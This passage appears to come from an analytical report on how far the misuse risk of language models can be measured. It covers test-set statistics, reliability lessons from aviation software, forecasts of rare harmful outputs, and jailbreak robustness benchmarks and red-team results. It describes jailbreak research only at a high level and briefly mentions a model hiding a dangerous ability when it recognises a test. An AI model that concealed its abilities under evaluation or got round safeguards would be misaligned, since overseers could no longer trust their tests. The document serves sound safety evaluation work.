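| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model that passes 3,000 tests may fail far less often than once in 1,000 times, but the tests don't show it. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a model with a failure rate exactly at the bound would pass all the tests one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

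Public test sets are small by this standard. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520. A run with no failures shows only that the model fails at most once in 174 queries, and a model that fails once in 1,000 would have such a run 59 per cent of the time. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so a run with no failures would show a failure rate of at most one in 701.

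These sizes are adequate for common failures. Suppose a provider says it has halved the rate of harmful answers from one in 100 to one in 200, and a sceptic gives this even odds. If the model then gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the sceptic should put the chance that the rate is still one in 100 at only about 7 per cent. If the claimed fall is from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Diab's doubt about measurement is therefore wrong for frequent failures but increasingly right as failures get rarer. This limit matters because people will tolerate the worst harms only if they are very rare.

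The rule also assumes that tests are independent, which they seldom are. Test writers often produce many prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The tester's 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 300.

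Published results often omit what a reader needs for these calculations. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled answers to each, in which four prompts produced an answer worse than a refusal. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, but not how often a user sending these prompts would get a bad answer, because the report doesn't state how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. A rate of 0 per cent reported without the number of tests or the rounding convention is even less informative. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), such a figure doesn't establish that there were no failures. A rate of 0.4 per cent, for example, becomes 0 when rounded to the nearest whole number.

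### The same limit in older software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft and shut down reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

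They then examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the trend. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of running time.

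The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as a single program would need.

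A provider that layers several safeguards faces the same difficulty. Suppose a model's trained refusals, input filter and output filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion, but a request in an obscure language might get past all three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result for systems that fail only when every layer fails. If the layers' failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the layers separately gives no better bound on the system's failure rate than testing the whole system.

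Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. A tester who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure must already have seen a billion, or have had good reason for confidence before the test began.

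A record of success with earlier products is a weak reason to trust the next one. Littlewood and Strigini, assuming no prior opinion about a method, put the chance that it will succeed next time, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A provider whose last eight models all proved safe enough would have a 90 per cent chance of success with the ninth, even assuming that it is the same sort of product. They thought that better statistical methods would not help much, because there was too little evidence.

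Their paper also weakens the comparison with aviation. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, often cited in the debate about AI, excluded software faults, even though software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles a language model. The certification guidance for aircraft software called for good engineering practice and gave no failure probability, on the grounds that nobody had a reliable way to estimate one.

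### Replies to the infeasibility argument

Butler and Finelli conceded that the argument doesn't apply to every system. If a system received one input a day in use and a tester could run ten a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. They thought this was little help with flight control systems, which receive inputs at least ten times a second.

Cheaper computers have since let testers simulate far more hours of operation, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted when they looked back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They also objected that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software, as some readers thought. The limit, they wrote, depends on the system and the evidence available. But with very long tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that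 checks the answers is correct.

This reply suits language models well. Three billion queries is a few days' traffic for a large provider, so the number of tests required does not by itself rule out testing. Judging the answers is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, three billion tests will produce 30,000 false alarms, and somebody has to check each one before concluding that the tests found no harmful answers. If the judge also misses some kinds of harmful answer altogether, running more tests will not reveal them.

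Some safety engineers refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Others have used the infeasibility argument to defend certification without numerical estimates. Littlewood and Strigini replied to both groups that a dispute over which practices prevent more accidents is a dispute about probabilities. They seem right that people need to reason about probabilities, but their argument doesn't show that people can estimate them accurately.

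Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a calculation that should worry anyone who relies on a very low figure. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, as their makers claim, but the other 10 per cent prove much worse and have one on every hundredth flight. For a passenger who doesn't know which kind of aircraft this is, the risk is

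0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2 ≈ 10^−3

or one in 1,000. The claimed rate contributes almost nothing to the result, which depends on how often such claims are wrong. Strigini's remedy is to add weaker backup claims that would hold even if the main one failed, and then to let a period of closely monitored, trouble-free operation restore confidence. Backup claims can be ready before release, but the operating record comes only afterwards.

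### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

The rule of three uses only one fact about each test, whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) presents a way to learn more from each query. Because a model picks its words partly at random, a query that it nearly always refuses may occasionally draw a harmful answer. The chance of this is the query's elicitation probability. A test that tries each query once can't distinguish between two refused queries, even if one would draw a harmful answer once in fifty attempts and the other once in a billion.

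Their method uses these probabilities to forecast the worst query among a much larger number:

1. Put *m* queries to the model and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). A higher score means a higher probability, and the two logarithms bring very different probabilities onto a manageable scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of all the queries scored at least that high. For the top score the share is 1/*m*, for the next 2/*m*, and so on.
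4. Plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which appears as a straight line on this plot once the scores are high enough. They give an informal argument for this assumption and test it with experiments.

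In an invented example of a test with 1,000 queries, the ten most dangerous have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, and the worst has 10^−4. One query in 100 therefore reaches 10^−8 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4, so a tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase halves it again, and the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−2 and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10^−1. With one attempt per query, this model would almost certainly have passed the test, even though the queries it received after release would include one that works one time in ten.

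A model can also be dangerous when none of its queries is. If people send *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. The method forecasts aggregate risk by drawing probabilities at random from the measured values and, for the rarest queries, from the extended line.

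In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information on each of 19 topics. They then made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all sample sizes, their method, which uses only the highest scores, underestimated the worst query's probability 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate the risk, which is the better error for a safety test to make.

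The errors could still be large. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably matter little, since the forecast and the true value could both be tiny, and the average difference between them was less than two percentage points. But a provider that needs to know whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion can't rely on a single forecast of this kind.

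Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, although it could convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that signaled the information. These forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and three times out of four they correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

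The key assumption is that test queries and queries after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release to satisfy it. They acknowledge that users may find new applications and that attackers may change their methods, but their experiments cover neither. Their forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to hold that far, but nobody can check this before release without running the enormous test that the forecast is meant to replace. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to extending trends in software failures.

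### Follow-up work in 2026

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why these probabilities are worth measuring. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most predictable answer, but after 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

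They then reduced the number of samples needed with a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal computations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a provider has but an outside auditor often doesn't.

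Both Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) propose using better estimates of this kind in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Angell and colleagues also used their own estimates to predict the worst risk among queries they had held back, with good results. But they had made 25 rewordings of each request and divided them all at random, so nearly all the held-back queries differed only in wording from queries used to make the estimates. After release, a model will also receive requests that nobody thought to test.

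*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate. Engineers similarly choose a design partly because they can analyse it. This fine-tuning might make forecasts more trustworthy, although a model that fails predictably could still fail too often.

### A certificate with a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl's certification scheme uses a statistical tool called RoMA to check a system against the failure limit that a public authority has set. The tool starts with one input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly disturbed copies, perhaps with different amounts of glare. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the tail of the curve gives the probability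 that a random disturbance will cause an error, even if none of the copies did. If the scores don't fit the curve, the tool first tries a mathematical transformation. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats the process for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl cite a validation of RoMA on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA works for failure rates of several per cent, but hardly any evidence that it works for a rate of one in a billion, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times that rate.

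The margin for sampling error causes trouble at such low rates too. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of samples needed for a margin *ε*, with a probability *α* of being wrong, is

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*ε*²)

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system, a limit of one failure in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, but don't calculate the number of samples. With a margin of one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take about 73 years at a billion tests a second. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 4.6 billion tests are enough for the same confidence, provided that none fails. Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that using it could mean denying certificates to systems that are safe enough. Their braking example demonstrates the procedure, and they leave certifying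 a real deployed system to future work.

The assumption of a normal distribution also may not hold for language models. When researchers simulated typing errors by changing random characters in prompts, the scores often failed the test for normality, even after transformation. RoMA's estimate was still accurate in one check, at 94.44 per cent against a true value of 94.61, but its formal guarantee requires normality. Levy and Perl suggest choosing a nearby range of inputs where the assumption does hold, such as prompts with some words replaced by synonyms. The guarantee would then not cover typing errors, even if those were the regulator's concern.

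The scheme follows aviation in treating failures as random events, so it excludes deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for the rare disturbance that works. The certificate could be very useful for a narrow product with ordinary users and a failure limit of around one in 100. A regulator would learn much less from it about a general-purpose model that anyone can query.

### Changes of wording

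Levy and Perl report that minor changes in syntax make leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. They take the figure from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), an article by Stanovsky, Keydar, Perl and Habba. Perl co-wrote both works, and they should not count as independent findings.

Angell and colleagues found separate evidence of the same weakness. They asked another model, Grok-3, to reword the harmful requests without trying to trick anyone. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, drew a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 about once in a million attempts. The most effective of the 25 rewordings raised the rate to 19 per cent. This example is extreme and the models were small, but it shows that a precise measurement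 for one wording may reveal little about another. A test set with only one version of each request can miss a failure that an ordinary user would come across by chance.

Real queries differ from test prompts in more than wording. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so test prompts that look nothing like everyday questions might still resemble real attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

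The mismatch matters because the upper bound from a clean result, though mathematically sound, can be extended to other queries only if there is reason to think they are like those in the test. A model that fails only in Welsh will pass a test in English, however many questions the test has.

### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

Tests can also fail to show what a model is able to do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. A model may do badly on a laboratory-planning task because the tester phrased it poorly, allowed too few attempts or gave the model no tools, while a more skilful user could get a good answer from it. This is a serious problem for capability thresholds, because the provider may place the model in too low a tier, and repeating the same inadequate test won't correct the mistake.

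Kaur proposes measuring the test procedure as well as the model. Suppose a team of experts would draw out a dangerous ability 90 per cent of the time if the model had it, and would wrongly report success 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the chance that the model has the ability was 50 per cent before the test, it falls to 10 per cent when the team fails. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. Skilled testing can therefore be much more efficient than the rule of three suggests. However, the team's whole effort counts as one test, even if it tries a hundred prompts, because the experts choose each prompt based on the last answer.

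How much a team's failure to find an ability shows depends as much on how often the team raises false alarms as on how often it succeeds. If the team would report success 85 per cent of the time even with a model that lacked the ability, its failure would lower the chance that the model has the ability only from 50 to 40 per cent.

To find the first of these rates, a provider can test the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, much as a chemist checks a test on a sample that contains the substance. The result may be too optimistic if the new model recognises the test and hides the ability. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that figure, an outsider who reads that experts found no dangerous ability can't tell how much this should lower the estimated risk.

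## Why new jailbreaks limit estimates made before release

People who want to misuse a model look for inputs that the provider missed, so their queries won't resemble the ones in the provider's tests. Diab's doubts about measurement rest mainly on this problem. The premise is that residual misuse risk depends on how often safeguards will fail against the attacks people use after release, and that some of those attacks don't exist yet. A success rate measured on known attacks shows only how well the safeguards handle those attacks.

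Suppose a provider's safeguards stop 99 per cent of known attacks. After release, nine attempts in ten use known attacks, and the tenth uses a new method that works half the time. The overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

or about six times the rate in the test. Even if the provider improved its safeguards until they stopped every known attack, the rate would fall only to 5 per cent. Both figures for the new method are invented, and a provider doing this calculation before release would have to invent them too.

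### Whether a jailbreak exists, gets found and gets used

People who say that every model can be jailbroken may mean that some jailbreak always exists, that somebody will find one soon, or that somebody will use one to cause harm. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that every model can be jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Providers don't dispute this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full robustness as probably impossible for any AI model. The claim is a generalisation from experience and hasn't been proven, and failing to find a jailbreak wouldn't refute it. It also doesn't establish that the risk is unmeasurable, since insurers can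 price burglary cover even though a determined burglar can get through almost any front door.

How soon somebody is likely to find a jailbreak depends on the range of requests it has to work on. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one gets a model to do one particular thing. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users.

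The report came from Amazon researchers, who had first shared it with Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it knew of no universal jailbreak when it announced the model's return on 30 June. Outsiders found a narrow jailbreak in the model within days, while thousands of hours of searching produced no universal one.

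There is also evidence that people use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. These reports don't show how often jailbreaks lead to harm, because nobody knows how many people tried, how many gave up, or how many would have succeeded without the model.

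After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that helps distinguish these claims. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the vulnerability, but it would get the lowest rating today because every vulnerability scanner detects it. A jailbreak's severity can therefore change after release even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

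### Testing with known attacks

The simplest way to measure robustness is to try a fixed set of attacks on every model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. They put each request to eight models with public weights, first plainly and then rewritten using known attacks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. For requests about weapons capable of mass harm, it rose from 3.65 per cent (seven of 192 answers) to 17.85 per cent.

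The averages combine very different results. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. The larger models may have recognised the attacks or misunderstood the rewritten requests. Only the first explanation would be good news about the safeguards, but Maple and colleagues can't tell from their results which is right.

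Their automated judge is another source of doubt. When they checked it against human labels, it had labelled 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers safe and 37.9 per cent of safe answers unsafe. If it made errors at these rates on the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 37.9 per cent, twice the reported average. Its error rates on the benchmark must therefore be different, presumably because the benchmark includes more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

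A perfect judge would not solve the problem of new attacks. Maple and colleagues deliberately used only existing attacks, taken from published research, practitioners and community submissions. Some were several years old, and the researchers couldn't always reproduce the success rates that the inventors had reported, possibly because newer models resist these attacks better. A model's score on a fixed set of attacks can therefore improve over the years while attackers move on to methods outside the set. The researchers keep their attacks secret, which stops developers from training against the test but doesn't keep it up to date.

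### Measuring the attacker's effort

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure how much an attacker would have to spend. They assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, and another 500 that experts had put together. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

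| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three, which puts the share of universal attacks in the pool at no more than about three in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the pool would therefore need at least about 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues convert a bound of this kind into dollars using the price of each query. Because the bound is on an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less. With a success rate of three in 1,000, about one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 tries. The bound also applies only to this pool of attacks, and FAR.AI warns in its announcement,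 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the bound is "not a certificate of safety".

The pool leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the input in response to the model's answers. This is a large omission. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) attributes most of the remaining failures of two well-defended models to adaptive attacks and reports that the models blocked nearly all of the static attacks tested.

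AISI's testers do adapt their attacks, and they developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, which may explain part of the difference, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch in July 2026, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. The testers had more access to the system than an ordinary user gets, so the public might need longer. OpenAI says it is still strengthening its defences against adaptive attacks.

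Expert hours are probably the most informative of these measures because they account for human ingenuity, and they show real progress. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, compared models released about six months apart. The time needed to jailbreak them rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies also found that more capable models were hardly any more resistant, and that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. The improvement came from providers' work on safeguards, which also explains why it was uneven. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content still took ten minutes.

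However, these times are weak statistical evidence. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, a single discovery after six hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average time of anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. On the same assumption, the times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in twenty. Skilled testers work more methodically than this assumes, so the real spread is probably narrower. But their times also depend on their tools and on what they learned from earlier models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of expert hours made before such a tool existed may be far too high for somebody who has it.

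Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, draw on a wider range of people. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one such programme produced a single universal jailbreak of an early version of the company's filters. But people may have found more jailbreaks than they reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the main programmes bind participants to secrecy indefinitely and let the company grade the severity of each finding by its own unpublished rules. Some researchers refuse these terms, and others post their jailbreaks online. People who intend to misuse a jailbreak have no reason to report it.

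### Whether anyone can estimate unseen attacks

None of these measures estimates how many successful attacks will be of a kind nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for similar problems while breaking codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

Suppose a provider has a record of 200 successful attacks, 30 of which are the only examples of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type is

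30 / 200 = 0.15

or 15 per cent. To see why, remove one attack from the record at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It will look new only if no other attack of its type is left, which is true of 30 of the 200.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Maple and colleagues sort jailbreaks into four broad families and 17 narrower mechanisms. With four families, 200 attacks would probably include several of each, and the estimate would be zero. If each of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations counted as a separate type, nearly every attack on record would be the only one of its type, and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. A provider would do better to group attacks that a single patch would stop, because a new type would then be one that existing patches miss.

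More seriously, the method assumes random draws from a population that doesn't change, but attackers don't choose at random. Among FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random ones were universal, against 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones. Timm and colleagues found that the experts mostly exploited weak areas that random search had already exposed. Random testing therefore indicated where the weaknesses were, but it badly underestimated how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

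Patching also changes the population. If the provider blocks every type of attack on its record and all the patches hold, the next successful attack is certain to be of a new type, so the correct figure is 100 per cent, not 15. There may still be far fewer successful attacks. If attackers went on choosing as before, successes would fall to 15 per cent of their former number. But attackers whose old methods have stopped working will put more effort into finding new ones, so the fall will be smaller, and the old record can't be used to estimate by how much.

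Software testers have faced part of this problem in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) asked how likely the next input is to reveal an error when none has appeared so far. They couldn't estimate this probability directly, so they used an upper bound, the chance that the next input reaches a part of the program that no earlier input has reached. Good-Turing methods can estimate that chance if the inputs are random. But many fuzzing tools keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators which ignore this effect, which they call adaptive bias, substantially understate the risk, and that a tester who relied on them might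 need to run the tool for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

They also developed estimators that allow for the bias, so adaptation alone doesn't rule out estimation. However, a fuzzing tool follows a known procedure, the program stays the same during the test, and the tester can record every input. A language model provider sees only the attacks that people report or its monitors detect, and attackers and safeguards both keep changing. Language models also have no agreed equivalent of "a part of the program that no input has reached". A high Good-Turing estimate would still be useful evidence that the provider's record is incomplete, but a low one would be only weak evidence that it is complete.

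### Cost, patching and expiry dates

A provider may be able to limit the risk from new jailbreaks without predicting them, for example by making them expensive to find. A cost of $14,000 might deter a casual attacker, but not a government. To estimate risk from that cost, the provider also needs to know who the attackers are and how they work. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for hacking in Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $581 if the attacker first screens out weak candidates with a few cheap tries, and about $6,200 otherwise. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every assumption they tried, so their method seems much better at ranking models than at estimating the cost of an attack. The first person to find a jailbreak may also publish it, which would let others use it for free.

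Providers can also set their filters to block requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A new jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then reaches mostly harmless material, and only a more powerful one reaches dangerous material. The margin gives some protection against attacks nobody has imagined, but legitimate users have more of their requests blocked. Anthropic's patch for the Amazon jailbreak blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

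Rapid patching limits how long each jailbreak is useful. If a universal jailbreak appears every 100 days on average, and the provider takes ten days to detect and block it, the model is exposed about 10 per cent of the time. Cutting the response to one day reduces exposure to about 1 per cent. The provider can estimate how often jailbreaks appear and how quickly it can block them from its experience with earlier models, without knowing what the next jailbreak will look like. But exposure begins when an attacker finds the jailbreak, which may be before the provider hears of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that reports often don't reach the right people. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

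A provider could also give its estimate an expiry date. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior opinion, testers who have spent 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak have an even chance of finding one in another 2,000 hours of similar effort. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account. If a model had 200 million users and one in a million spent ten hours attacking it, those 200 people would match the testers' 2,000 hours, quite possibly within a week. Most of them would be less skilled than the testers, so the estimate might last longer, but it should probably expire after weeks rather than years. The provider could renew it after each period with no known universal jailbreak, using evidence that was not available before release.

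An estimate should also expire whenever the provider changes the model. Expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.3 produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, but Timm and colleagues found none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### When the weights are public

These replies work much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can patch such a model centrally. The provider can publish a corrected version, but people can keep the old one and run it without the provider's filters or monitoring. The only safeguards left are then the ones trained into the model, and anyone with a copy can try to train those out. Davies found models with public weights about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An expiry date also loses most of its purpose,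 because when the estimate expires, the provider can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Removing dangerous material from the training data might be a more lasting safeguard, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in protein models with public weights, but that further training could undo it.

Models with public weights also reduce the value of safeguards on closed models. AISI found that two leading models with public weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even safeguards that resist every jailbreak will keep a given level of hacking ability from the public for only about half a year.

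Assessing risk is simpler in one respect when a model's weights are public, because the provider doesn't have to predict new jailbreaks. It can assume that somebody will defeat the safeguards and estimate the risk without them. Residual risk is then close to inherent risk, and the estimate depends mainly on what the model can do and what people would do with it.

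## What limited interpretability takes away from a risk estimate

Diab gives two main reasons why the risk of language models may stay hard to quantify, which are new jailbreaks and the fact that nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Risk can sometimes be measured without such an explanation. The shop with the refund bot could count wrong answers in its logs without knowing anything about the bot's weights. London insurers, who had records of fires in similar houses, sold fire cover about a century before chemists understood combustion. A provider without such records has to extend its test results to conditions it hasn't tested, and it needs some reason to think the results still hold there.

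### What a mechanism adds to a test result

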